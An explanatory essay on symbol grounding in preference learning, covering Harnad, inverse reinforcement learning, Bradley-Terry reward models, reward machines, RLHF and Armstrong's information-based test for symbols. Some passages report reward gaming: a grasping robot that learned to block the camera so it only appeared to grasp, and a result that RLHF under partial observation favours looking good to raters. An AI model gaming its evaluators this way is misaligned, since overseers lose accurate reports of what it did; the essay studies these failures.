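# Symbol grounding in preference learning

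## What is symbol grounding, and where does preference learning assume it?

Symbol grounding is the link between a symbol, such as a word or a variable inside a machine, and the feature of the world it stands for. Preference learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour, comparisons or corrections. Engineers use it to train machines on tasks when nobody can write down a satisfactory goal by hand. Preference learning relies on symbol grounding because people hold preferences in terms of concepts (a clean room, a safe distance, a helpful answer), and a machine can act on such a preference only if something inside it corresponds to the concept.

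Suppose engineers building a cleaning robot show people pairs of photographs of rooms and ask which room in each pair is cleaner. From a few thousand answers, they compute a reward function, a rule that gives every photograph a number, and the robot acts to make that number large. The engineers call the number "cleanliness", and the people who answered had in mind something like the absence of dirt. But the number is computed from pixels, and its name doesn't determine whether it tracks dirt, clutter, or how much light came through the window.

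### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990) set out the general difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, which criticized the theory that a mind is a symbol system. In such a system, explicit rules combine and recombine tokens (scratches on paper, events in a computer) purely by their shape. An onlooker can systematically assign meanings to the tokens, but the rules don't use those meanings.

Harnad's example has two versions. In the first, someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads her to more strings of characters, never to what they mean. Harnad considers this difficult but not impossible. People who decipher ancient scripts and secret codes do something similar, drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. In the second version, which he thinks is impossible, she has to learn Chinese as a first language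 from the same dictionary, so she has nothing outside it to connect the entries to. Harnad thinks a purely symbolic machine is in the same position. A Chinese reader can interpret its output, but the interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

Harnad argued that attaching a camera to a system is not enough to give its symbols meaning, because the world does not reach a camera already sorted into the categories that words name. He was answering a natural reply, which he attributes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor among others, that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought that phrase left nearly the whole problem unsolved. He separates two abilities. To tell two pictures of horses apart, a system only needs to overlay them and measure the mismatch. To identify a picture as a picture of a horse, it needs features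 that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and whatever else might pass for one. Raw images might be enough for identification if nature left wide gaps between categories, but the images shade into each other.

Harnad sketched a system built from the bottom up. It keeps analogue copies of sensory input, and feature detectors extract from them the features that members of a category share. Names attach to these detectors, and further symbols get their meaning from combinations of names, in strings of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". He thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the shared features.

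A modern robot with a camera and a neural network has, in outline, what Harnad asked for, but preference learning still faces a more practical form of his problem. The owner of a cleaning robot needs the variable it maximises to rise and fall with the cleanliness of her rooms, and to keep doing so once the robot acts on it. This requires less than Harnad wanted, since it involves no claim that the robot understands its symbols or that they have meaning "in themselves". But it also requires more, because a robot that maximises a misread variable will change the house to increase that variable, whereas misreading a passive symbol system only produces a wrong reading.

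### How a machine infers preferences

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and the machine searches by trial and error for a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) that collects a lot of reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead observes someone acting and looks for a reward function under which the behaviour makes sense. A cleaning robot, for example, would watch a housekeeper and work out what she is trying to achieve.

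In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They found that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, which they call degeneracy. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, any behaviour is optimal. To choose among these reward functions, they used a heuristic that favours the one that best distinguishes the observed policy from other policies.

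One reason to infer the housekeeper's reward function instead of copying the housekeeper's movements is that conditions change. Somebody who copies an expert driver's exact path will hit a car that was not there the day before. A reward function is also easier to transfer. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that it represents an agent's preferences succinctly and that a different agent can use it, even one that faces some additional situations. But the second agent must be able to detect what the reward function refers to. If a robot can't detect dust, a high value on "no dust on the shelf" is of no use to it, because it can't connect the word "dust" to anything it perceives.

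The other main route starts from comparisons, as in the example of the photographs. It needs a model of how a person's choice depends on what she values, and most work uses the Bradley-Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Strengths that have to stay positive are awkward to work with, so one writes p as exp(r), where the score r can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives

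P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If photograph A has a score of 2 and photograph B a score of 1, then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73 per cent. The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 95 per cent when A's score is 3 higher.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores from recorded answers. The scores start out arbitrary, and an algorithm adjusts them to make those answers as probable as it can. The usual penalty for an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. If the rater picks B, the next adjustment raises B's score and lowers A's. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction.

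In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace much of the work on both demonstrations and comparisons to the same assumption about people, called Boltzmann rationality. Under this assumption, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they get closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and a β of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

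The formula doesn't specify what A and B are. They could be rooms, photographs of rooms, or lists of measurements of rooms. Each family of methods defines A and B differently, and that definition is where it assumes grounding.

### Where the assumption enters

In the oldest family, the reward is a weighted sum, R(s) = w·φ(s), where s is the state of the world, φ(s) is a list of features of that state, each a number between 0 and 1, and w is a list of weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) illustrates this with highway driving, where the features include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. For the cleaning robot, the features might be the share of floor free of objects, the share of surfaces free of stains, and whether the bin is empty. With weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, a room with a clear floor, half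 its surfaces stained and an empty bin gets a reward of 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.65.

The learner doesn't know the weights w, but the designer gives it the features φ along with the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's result depends on φ. They add up how much of each feature a policy collects over time, counting later moments for less, and call the resulting list μ. The value of a policy is then w·μ. So if the robot finds a policy whose μ is within a small distance ε of the housekeeper's, its value is within ε of hers for every weighting the theory allows, and nobody has to find out which weighting was hers.

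However, the theorem guarantees that the robot matches the housekeeper only on the features *as the program computes them*. Suppose the second feature, which the designer named "free of stains", in fact measures how even the colour of a surface is. The proof still holds, but the robot can match the housekeeper's totals exactly in a house full of beige stains on beige carpet.

Abbeel and Ng noticed a related problem. They remark in a footnote that the true reward in driving is perhaps our "personal happiness", which is easy to state in English, and that the practical problem is to express it as a function of the states. They also treat the case in which the features cannot fully express the true reward, so that R(s) = w·φ(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is the leftover. The robot then does worse than the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest leftover in any state, which they describe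 as graceful degradation. It is graceful if the largest leftover is small, but "any state" includes states that the housekeeper never enters, such as a house with all its dirt under the rugs, and no number of demonstrations limits the leftover there. Their grid experiments could not show this problem, because they divided a 128-by-128 grid into 64 blocks, gave the learner one feature per block and placed the rewards by block, so the features could express the true reward by construction.

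A weighted sum over single states also has trouble with preferences about order and time, such as "mop only after vacuuming". Temporal logic handles these by using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to join statements that are true or false at each moment. A reward machine handles them similarly, but as a diagram with a few internal states. It moves between these states when certain statements become true, and gives reward on some of the moves.

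*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example in which an agent moves around a workplace, represented as a 12 by 9 grid, and earns a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. The agent's position alone does not determine the reward, because reaching the office earns it only if the agent has already visited the coffee machine. The reward machine's internal state records whether it has.

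A labelling function connects the grid to the reward machine and is the machine's only source of information about the world. At each step, the function takes the old state, the action and the new state, and returns the set of statements that are now true. The set contains "coffee" at one step and "office" at a later one, but it is empty at most steps. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) explicitly identifies labelling functions as the way reward machines have handled symbol grounding. According to Parac and colleagues, most methods that learn a reward machine from experience assume a perfect labelling function, and any error in detecting events leads such a method to learn an incorrect machine.

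Suppose the agent passes the coffee machine, goes on to the office and gets its reward, but the detector misses the coffee. The record then shows a reward only for going to the office, so a learner that has to fit this record will drop coffee from the task. The error in perception has become an error in the learned goal.

Outside a grid, detectors miss things. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car at a junction. Engineers can specify its proper behaviour exactly in temporal logic, but the car has to rely on cameras and laser sensors with a partly blocked view to detect whether a pedestrian is crossing or what colour the light is. A figure in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) shows the true labelling function for a ten-state workspace and the agent's estimate of it, which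 misplaces some of the coffee, office and obstacle labels. Research of this kind, including Parac and colleagues' method, has begun to relax the assumption that labels are accurate by working with uncertain labels or improving them during learning.

The third family does away with hand-made features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) start from almost the same household problem, a robot that should clean a table, and note that it is unclear how to write a suitable reward as a function of the robot's sensors. Earlier work on learning from comparisons had assumed a reward that was linear in hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a neural network that takes the agent's observation and action at each moment and returns a number.

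People saw pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which they preferred. A clip's score was the sum of the network's outputs over its length, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicted people's choices from these scores. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the network's current scores and produced new clips for people to compare. On Atari games and simulated robots, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions, and the experiments with real raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 answers, without anyone writing a feature for "backflip".

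This is real progress on Harnad's problem, roughly along the lines he proposed, since the network finds the features that matter for itself. But the network and the rater both work from observations of the world. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) uses s for the state of the world and P(o | s) for the probability that a person receives observation o in that state. The paper proves that when people see only part of the state, the usual training procedure favours policies that maximise how good events *look to the human*. The difference hardly matters for a backflip in a simulator, because the clip shows nearly everything there is to see. It matters more for a photograph of a living room, which leaves out the dirt under the sofa.

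The Bradley-Terry formula also offers little protection against mistakes that raters share. It treats people's answers as a noisy reflection of underlying scores, and Christiano and colleagues add a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random. Both assumptions allow for scattered mistakes, which average out over many answers. But if every rater misjudges the same kind of photograph in the same direction, the errors don't average out, and more data only narrows the model's estimate around the wrong score.

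### Three links under one word

The claim that a robot's concept of "clean" is well grounded could mean any of three things: that the raters' judgments follow the state of the room, that the robot's internal variable follows it, or that the robot's variable corresponds to the raters' concept. One of these can be true while another is false, and robots have failed, or could fail, at each.

*Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of its work with Christiano and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the link between the person's concept and the world broke. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters knew what grasping is, but the flat picture gave them too little sense of depth to apply the concept correctly. OpenAI then added thick white lines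 to the scene so that raters could judge distance.

The reward model seems, from that account, to have learned the raters' judgments rather well. Engineers usually check such models by holding back some of the comparisons and measuring how well the model predicts them, so a model that shares the raters' mistake passes. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37 per cent of the comparisons for each of their networks.

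Li and colleagues illustrate the link between the learner's concept and the world with a robot that moves on a grid, digging up gold and bringing it to a depot. Four cells contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot cannot reliably tell the metals apart, so for each cell it has only a degree of belief that digging there will yield gold. For one of the pyrite cells, that belief is 0.6. If the robot counts anything above 0.5 as gold, it digs there, records that it has gold, and carries that error through the rest of the episode.

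Keeping the doubt as a probability can make matters worse. Suppose the robot keeps digging in the same cell and treats each dig as independent evidence. Its belief that it now holds gold rises from 0.6 to 0.84 and then to 0.94, even though it has collected only pyrite. Li and colleagues trace this kind of failure to correlated errors, because querying the same detector again about the same rock adds no new information. The designers want gold and the reward machine rewards gold, so the failure in this example doesn't come from a misunderstanding about the goal.

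Li and colleagues can train their robot to cope because they assume it observes the true reward during training, though not afterwards. A preference learner does not observe the true reward during training, because that reward is what it is trying to infer.

The cleaning robot shows how the link between the two concepts can fail even when both are well grounded. Suppose the raters inspect real rooms and can tell dirt from clutter, and the robot has accurate detectors for dirt and for objects lying about. Suppose also that every room in the training set was as cluttered as it was dirty, so the two detectors always gave the same reading. A reward would then give each room the same score whether it put all its weight on dirt, put it all on clutter, or divided it between them, so all these rewards would predict the raters' answers equally well. If the fitting procedure settles on clutter, the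 robot will put the toys away and leave the grease on the stove, because its concept of clutter, though well grounded, is not what the raters meant. Whether more preference data could ever rule this out is a difficult question.

The families of methods rely on these links differently. A designer who writes a stain detector and names it "free of stains" asserts two of them, that the detector works and that stains are what people mind. A designer who writes a labelling function does the same. No designer makes such claims for a neural reward model. Fitting the comparisons ties the model to the raters on the training examples, and the rest depends on how well the raters could see and how the model generalizes to new cases.

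The distinction matters in practice because the fixes have little in common. Raters who cannot see under the sofa need a better view. A robot that mistakes pyrite for gold needs a better sensor, or at least a better account of its own errors. If dirt and clutter always appeared together, the makers need photographs of tidy but dirty rooms and cluttered but clean ones. A better camera for the raters or the robot would not help in that case.

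### Preferences without reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute an assumption behind all of this, that a preference, once correctly tied to the world, is the right thing to learn. They argue that preference is a *thin* concept, because mathematically it is only an ordering of two options and carries no information about why one ranks higher. People mostly decide using thicker concepts, such as helpfulness, honesty or health, which both describe and evaluate. A learner that records only the ordering loses this content and is unlikely to extend a person's preferences to new cases in ways that person would endorse.

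Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider making helpfulness a feature in φ, but they think this oversimplifies. Judging whether an action was helpful requires estimating what the other person was trying to do and whether the action served that goal. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what is already known in the field. These computations have much more structure than a stain detector. They would rather model a decision in stages. Separate procedures evaluate the options under each concept, a further step weighs the results against each other where possible, and then a choice follows.

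The objection about features applies mostly to how engineers define φ in practice. Nothing in R(s) = w·φ(s) requires φ to be simple, and a program that estimates someone's goals can be a feature as long as the state includes the information it needs. The objection about weighing is more fundamental, because a weighted sum ranks every pair of options, including pairs that a person would decline to rank.

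The complaint about lost reasons also applies to the photographs. One rater, a parent, picks room A because a baby will crawl on the floor, and another, a host, picks it because guests are coming. Both answers enter the data as "A preferred to B". Then the robot finds a product that makes floors gleam but leaves a toxic film. The parent would never allow it and the host might not care, but the robot can't tell from their identical answers which of them it is working for.

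## When does an internal variable stand for something in the world?

An engineer needs a test to tell whether a reward model's output labeled "cleanliness" stands for actual cleanliness. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed one in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018). By his definition, a variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a variable x in the world, within a set of environments E, if and only if knowing X allows one to predict x well within E.

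Armstrong called this solution "derisively simple", and it doesn't address much of what worried Harnad, since X doesn't have to mean anything to the agent. Armstrong was responding to an old dispute about whether a thermostat has beliefs about temperature. The philosopher John Searle said it doesn't. Armstrong thinks the real problem is that the thermostat's internal variable tracks temperature only in narrow circumstances. If somebody replaces the wire leading from the thermometer, the reading will have nothing to do with temperature. If somebody leaves the thermometer in the sun, the reading will be too high, whereas a person in charge of it would move it into the shade.

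### Bits and burglars

Armstrong suggested measuring the link by mutual information, which is the amount by which learning X reduces one's uncertainty about x. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty about a fair coin before it lands. For an event with probability p, the uncertainty (or entropy) is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This equals 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Mutual information is then

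I(X; x) = H(x) − H(x | X),

where H(x | X) is the average uncertainty about x that remains for someone who knows X.

Armstrong later decided that detecting an intruder was a better example than temperature. In his example, x is whether someone is in a greenhouse that starts out empty. The simplest detector is an alarm on the door, which goes off when the door opens and breaks an electric circuit. Suppose that an intruder gets in on half of all nights and that nothing else ever opens the door. If every intruder uses the door, the alarm carries 1 bit of information about x, enough to remove all uncertainty.

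Now suppose half of the intruders climb through a window. The alarm rings on a quarter of nights, and on those nights there is certainly an intruder. On the other three quarters, there is still a one in three chance of an intruder, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so the alarm now carries only 0.31 bits about intruders. But it still carries 0.81 bits about whether the door opened, which is the full entropy of an event that happens one night in four. If the alarm's variable stands for anything in this second set of environments, it stands for the door.

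The definition has to name E, the set of environments, because a symbol can work in some environments and fail in others. According to Armstrong, people who claim that an agent has a symbol for something nearly always give an example in which the symbol works, and their opponents reply with an environment in which it fails. Both can be right, and once they name the environments they mean, they can settle the matter by counting errors.

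Armstrong's other detectors work in wider sets of environments. A heat camera that responds to anything of roughly human size and temperature catches people who come through the window. However, a bear might set it off, and a burglar can blind it by spraying the lens with paint that blocks infrared. If one intruder in ten does this and there are no false alarms, the camera carries 0.76 bits of information. A human guard is harder to fool. A well-funded person who watches the greenhouse full time and can add cameras or crowds of onlookers is harder still, and a superintelligent robot doing the same job is the hardest to fool.

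Even so, the sets of environments where each detector works aren't nested. The door alarm catches a burglar who blinds the camera and then walks in through the door. Someone disguised as a table might get past the guard but not the camera. Armstrong adds that any detector that runs on a computer, even a superintelligent one, must fail in some absurdly complicated environments, so in that sense no symbol is perfectly grounded. He claims only that the better detectors work in a larger share of the environments we should expect to meet.

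Mutual information has two limitations that matter if the variable is a goal. Because it is an average, calculating it requires a probability for each environment as well as a list of them, and rare errors hardly affect it. If one intruder in a thousand uses the window, the alarm still carries more than 0.99 bits, but a burglar who knows about the alarm will use the window every time. A robot that pursues a variable is somewhat like that burglar, because its actions change how often the rare cases occur.

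The measure also ignores direction. An alarm that rings every night except when there is an intruder carries as much information about intruders as one that rings only when there is an intruder, and anyone who knows how it is wired can use it. But by the same measure, a cleaning robot whose "cleanliness" variable is highest in the dirtiest rooms has a symbol for cleanliness, even though it would make rooms dirtier by trying to increase that variable. A test for goals therefore has to check whether the variable rises or falls with the thing it is supposed to stand for, as well as how much information it carries.

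### Cats that are always black

Suppose someone trains a neural network to separate photographs of black cats from photographs of white dogs. In training, the network's output carries 1 bit about whether the animal is a cat and 1 bit about whether it is black. According to Armstrong, asking which of these the output stands for has no real meaning within the training environment, because it contains no white cats or black dogs. "Cat" and "black" are synonyms there, so an engineer could label the output with either word, or with a mixture of the two, equally well.

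Suppose a network has seen only black cats and white dogs. The question of whether its output stands for "cat" or "black" becomes meaningful when the environment also includes white cats and black dogs. If all four kinds are equally common and the network responds to colour, its output still carries 1 bit of information about whether an animal is black, but none about whether it is a cat.

Armstrong calls the things that normally vary together with a concept its *web of connotations*. The web of "cat" includes "black" in the training photographs, but in the wider world it includes "has paws" and "gives birth to live young" and not "black". Webs also change over time. "Has fur" used to be more strongly connected to "cat" than it is now, and "gives birth to live young" could drop out within a century or so if people start breeding cats in artificial wombs. For "clean", the web might include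 a smell of soap, somebody having worked on the room that morning, and a clear floor, which a photographer could easily fake.

Armstrong wanted the test for a larger project, in which a machine would read people's preferences from their mental models of the world. If someone wishes to be rich, the machine can't use that wish until it works out what in her brain corresponds to "I", "rich" and "I wish". Armstrong thinks the web of connotations makes this easier than it sounds. Her wish is about ordinary life, where the things connected with being rich mostly go together, so it makes little difference which of them the machine picks out.

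I expect that argument to hold for describing what people want now, but acting on their wishes is riskier, because a capable machine could create situations in which those things no longer occur together. Some concepts, such as "natural", may have no clear meaning outside a narrow range of settings. In such cases, Armstrong advises checking that x is well defined before blaming anyone for failing to track it.

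### The waterfall

The test so far has relied on sensible choices of x. Without some restriction on those choices, almost any variable passes.

Suppose the greenhouse guard's variable is 1 when he thinks somebody is inside and 0 when he thinks nobody is. A nearby waterfall is never in exactly the same state twice. Over six nights, the guard's variable is 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, while the waterfall goes through states a, b, c, d, e and f. If we define y as "the waterfall is in state a, d or e", the guard's variable predicts y without error, so it technically meets the definition of a symbol for a fact about the waterfall.

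Philosophers including Searle and Hilary Putnam have used a similar argument against the view that the mind is a computer. Under the laws of physics, each initial state of a waterfall leads to a different final state. An observer can number the initial states in any order, then number the final states so that the water's behavior, read through this numbering, matches any calculation, such as choosing a move in chess. According to the argument, a computation has only the meaning an observer gives it, because the observer chooses the numbering.

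Using a waterfall to play chess would require one program to turn the board position into a state of the water and another to turn the resulting state into a move. Those programs would almost certainly have to compute the move themselves, so they would play just as well without the waterfall. Nobody has proved this, but it suggests a useful standard. A translation between two systems is evidence of a real link only if the translating procedure is too weak to solve the problem alone.

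The definition of y fails that standard. On the seventh night, the waterfall is in a new state, g, and nobody can tell whether g belongs on the list without looking at the guard's variable. After a thousand nights, the definition has grown to hundreds of entries, each copied from the guard. By contrast, "There is a person in the greenhouse" is the same short phrase every night. Armstrong therefore proposes penalising complicated definitions and requiring that x make sense without reference to X. He allows some exceptions, such as testing "a white swan" as well as "a swan", because the comparison may reveal that somebody's concept leaves out black swans.

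### Newman's objection

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, raised a more general version of the difficulty as an objection to Bertrand Russell's theory of how we know the parts of nature that we don't perceive. As *Is Structure Not Enough* explains the theory, what we know about those parts is their structure, meaning the pattern of relations among them. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members has relations that fit any given pattern.

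For example, suppose that, according to a theory, the world contains three things, and some relation R holds between the first and the second and between the second and the third. The theory is true of any three spoons if we define R as the relation that holds between spoon 1 and spoon 2, between spoon 2 and spoon 3, and nowhere else. We could define R the same way for three planets or three people, so observation can only tell us how many things there are.

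Chalmers's *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality* describes a problem for theories of meaning in which every word gets its reference only from a description made of other words. The whole set of descriptions then fits any world with enough things in it, in countless ways. This resembles Harnad's example of trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, and a theorem explains why nobody could do it. A learner that knows only how its own variables relate to one another has the same problem.

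So something outside the structure has to fix what at least some of the symbols refer to. Perception is an obvious candidate. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that Russell already had an answer, because he held that we perceive some relations directly, and this connects a claim about structure to experience closely enough that the claim isn't trivial. A robot's sensors partly fix what its symbols refer to, though Harnad's point about cameras still applies.

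The philosopher David Lewis proposed a different constraint. He thought that when several candidates fit what speakers say about a word equally well, the word refers to the most *natural* one, roughly the one that is easiest to define in terms of fundamental physics. "Gold" then refers to the element and not to the mixed category of gold and fool's gold. Chalmers agrees about gold, but he doubts that naturalness fixes reference independently of what speakers think. If it did, "Europe" might refer to a rectangle, and everyone would be wrong about its borders. He thinks "gold" refers to the element largely because speakers judge that it does once they know the facts. On his view, naturalness matters only because it is already part of what speakers believe about gold. He grants that Newman's problem requires some constraint from outside those beliefs. A follower of Lewis could reply that naturalness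 only decides between candidates that fit speakers' beliefs equally well, but Chalmers finds that view odd and would look for the outside constraint elsewhere.

Armstrong's penalty on complexity has a similar weakness, because a definition is simple or complicated only relative to some language. Computing the average brightness of a photograph takes one line of code, while detecting the absence of dirt takes far more. If both predict the robot's variable equally well, the penalty favours brightness. That might be a fair guess about what the robot has learned, but it would be a bad guess about what the raters meant, because people have a short word for clean and rarely think about average brightness. So I think the penalty needs a different language for interpreting people than for interpreting machines, which the test doesn't supply.

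### Foxes in bad light

Philosophers of mind met a related problem while trying to explain how thoughts can be about things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* surveys theories that start from the idea that a mental symbol means *dog* because dogs cause it. But a fox in bad light can cause the same symbol. We would normally say that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog, so a causal theory has to explain why her symbol doesn't mean *dog or fox*, which would make her correct. This is known as the disjunction problem, and its best-known formulation was given in 1984 by Jerry Fodor, whose reply about connecting symbols to the world Harnad rejected.

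Suppose that out of 100 animals, 40 are dogs, 10 are foxes in bad light and 50 are neither, and that the symbol becomes active for the dogs and the foxes. It carries the full 1 bit of information about "dog or fox", but only 0.61 of a possible 0.97 bits about "dog". If we choose the description that the symbol predicts best, we will therefore choose "dog or fox". Similarly, the guard's variable fits "an intruder, or a convincing mannequin" better than it fits "an intruder", and the robot that dug up pyrite in Li and colleagues' example could count as infallible about "gold or pyrite".

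Causal chains are just as troublesome. A dog produces a pattern on the retina, and the pattern produces the symbol, so why does the symbol mean *dog* and not *pattern on the retina*? Similarly, the greenhouse intruder opens the door, which breaks the circuit, which sets off the alarm. If each step affects the alarm only through the next one, a theorem called the data-processing inequality guarantees that the alarm carries at least as much information about the nearer steps as about the farther ones. For a cleaning robot, the image on the camera chip is a nearer step than the floor.

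One attempt to solve the disjunction problem appeals to normal conditions, an idea Dennis Stampe introduced in 1977. The rings in a tree stump mean years of growth because a tree adds one ring a year when the weather is normal, even though a very bad season may leave no ring. Similarly, a symbol might mean *dog* because only dogs cause it in good light, at a reasonable distance and with nothing in the way.

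This looks much like naming E, and Fodor's objections to it help show how much Armstrong's definition leaves open. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the symbol might mean *dog in good light*, since that is what causes it under those conditions. Even if it means *dog* when the light is good, we still need to explain why it means *dog* at dusk rather than something else. A dog also produces a retinal pattern in good light, so specifying normal conditions doesn't settle which link in the causal chain the symbol stands for.

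Armstrong doesn't have to answer the question about dusk, because his test covers only environments in E. But a robot's owner needs an answer. If the robot's variable tracks dirt by day, she wants to be able to say that at night it still stands for dirt but gives wrong readings, not that it has started to stand for shadows.

Other philosophers appeal to function. Fred Dretske, who based his theory on the mathematics of information, added that a symbol can have the function of indicating something, and later theorists traced such functions to natural selection or learning. A symbol can then be mistaken, because it can fail to perform its function. The greenhouse alarm was installed to detect intruders, so it fails when a burglar comes through the window, even if it accurately reports on the door. The idea is harder to apply to a trained reward model. Its makers intend it to track cleanliness,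 but training selected it for predicting raters' answers, and the two functions differ whenever the raters are wrong.

Fodor proposed a third approach, in which foxes cause the symbol only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still cause it if foxes didn't. According to the Encyclopedia, none of these approaches has won general agreement, and each attempt to pick out the right causes risks tacitly relying on meaning. That is a serious failing in a theory meant to explain meaning from scratch. An engineer has an easier task because the raters already mean something by "clean". She can take x from them and ask how well the robot's variable tracks it.

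### Who chooses the variables?

Armstrong regards his method as a check on variables chosen for other reasons. He warns that it fails if maximising the correlation itself becomes the goal, and he gives reasons involving both the internal variable and the thing in the world it is meant to stand for.

Adjusting x to fit X better leads to cases like the waterfall, or the guard who is never wrong about intruders-or-mannequins. Adjusting X to fit x better creates a subtler problem. A superintelligence with access to everything a person senses could work out the temperature of the room far more accurately than she can by noticing that she feels hot. Its estimate would be a function of her internal state and would correlate closely with temperature, but it wouldn't be her estimate, because nothing in her own thinking uses it.

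The cleaning robot computes its "cleanliness" number from the pixels of a photograph, so by the data-processing inequality the number can't carry more information about dirt than the pixels do. If we looked for the variable in the robot with the most information about dirt, the entire photograph would therefore do at least as well as the cleanliness number. But the photograph is the robot's evidence about dirt, and the robot's goal depends on what it does with that evidence.

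So we need some independent reason to count X as the agent's own variable. In a program, an engineer can look at the named variables. For a person, Armstrong suggests looking at which parts of the brain respond to the question "Are you feeling hot?" and which produce the answer. A better-correlated variable can be legitimate if the person really uses it. For example, someone who has practised estimating temperatures can write her estimates down. Armstrong finds other cases less clear, such as a person who has an accurate gut feeling about whom to trust but hardly ever acts on it.

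Readers who commented on *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* thought the whole difficulty lay here. One complained that Armstrong had assumed an ontology (a set of things and properties for describing the world) without being entitled to it. Another argued that treating variables as the basic unit crosses the gap between symbol and meaning before the analysis starts. A child understands cups by using them long before she has a word for them, and the word could be any noise, as long as other people agree on it.

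I think the readers are right about the philosophical problem. Someone who already has X, x and a way of measuring both has done most of what Harnad found hard. The objection is weaker against the engineering use of the test. A reward model's output is X, so nobody has to search for it, and an inspector can visit a few hundred rooms and record how dirty they are. But the grounding then comes from the inspector's own concept of dirt, and the test can only show whether the robot's variable agrees with that concept. Even this comparison is impossible for something nobody can inspect directly, such as a person's happiness.

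### Reading another agent's symbols

A preference learner has to interpret people's symbols as well as its own. *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (Armstrong, 2020) approaches this through an imaginary encyclopaedia that describes the world in detail but is written in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. The book is nearly useless on its own. A short text in both Linear A and English, if it were enough to decipher the script, would make the whole encyclopaedia readable. The bilingual text would contain very little information compared with the encyclopaedia, and the number of bits in the encyclopaedia would stay the same.

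The short text is enough because the Minoan author and the English reader live in the same world. The author's grounding, gA, maps features of that world, F, to her symbols, and the reader's grounding, gB, maps the same features to his. The bilingual text lets him translate her symbols into his by inverting gA and then applying gB. Some key might also turn a book of random characters of the same length into a true description of the world, but that key would have to contain essentially all of the description. As with the waterfall, the size of the key needed shows whether the original had any meaning to translate.

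Armstrong then drops the assumption that the world comes with ready-made features, since even "human being" is very hard to define in terms of physics. What remains is one agent's estimate of another. Let fA be a symbol of agent A, such as a count of the people in a room, and let f\*A be agent B's interpretation of it. To work out what A's count probably is, B has to make guesses about A's experience, about how A's symbols respond to that experience, and about which of A's concepts go together. B then averages over those guesses. B considers the symbol *perfectly grounded* if B has a feature fB of its own such that, for every value n and every history hB that B might have experienced,

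QB(f\*A = n | hB, gB) = QB(fB = n | hB, gB).

QB is the probability that B assigns. B's best guess about A's count is the same as its best guess about the actual count, whatever B has seen.

As Armstrong says, this is too much to ask of anyone. B should trust A's count when A is in the room and B is outside, but not when they have changed places. Suppose a robot sees a fresh coffee stain in the kitchen while its owner is at work. It might put the chance that she believes the kitchen is clean at 90 per cent, and the chance that it is clean at 5 per cent. Her concept of "clean" is fine, but she hasn't seen the stain. A robot that aimed at what she *believes* about the kitchen would leave the stain alone until she got home. The learner therefore has to separate her concept from her information, so Armstrong asks what A's symbols are grounded as, and in which contexts, rather than whether they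 are well grounded.

Oddly, as Armstrong acknowledges, the definition also allows B to be completely wrong about what goes on inside A and still find A's symbols perfectly grounded. Suppose A feels fear and disgust together only when she is cold. B might treat the combination as a single symbol, "cold", and use it to predict the temperature correctly, although A has no such symbol. That is good enough for measuring temperature, but less reassuring if B is a machine that acts for her. If fear and disgust one day came together for some other reason, B might turn up the heating, which wouldn't help her.

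People do better than this with one another partly because they talk, which brings their concepts closer to rough agreement. But the philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that even a careful translator could settle what a word refers to. In his example, a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean *rabbit*, but also *food*, *let's go hunting*, *there will be a storm tonight* or *undetached rabbit part*.

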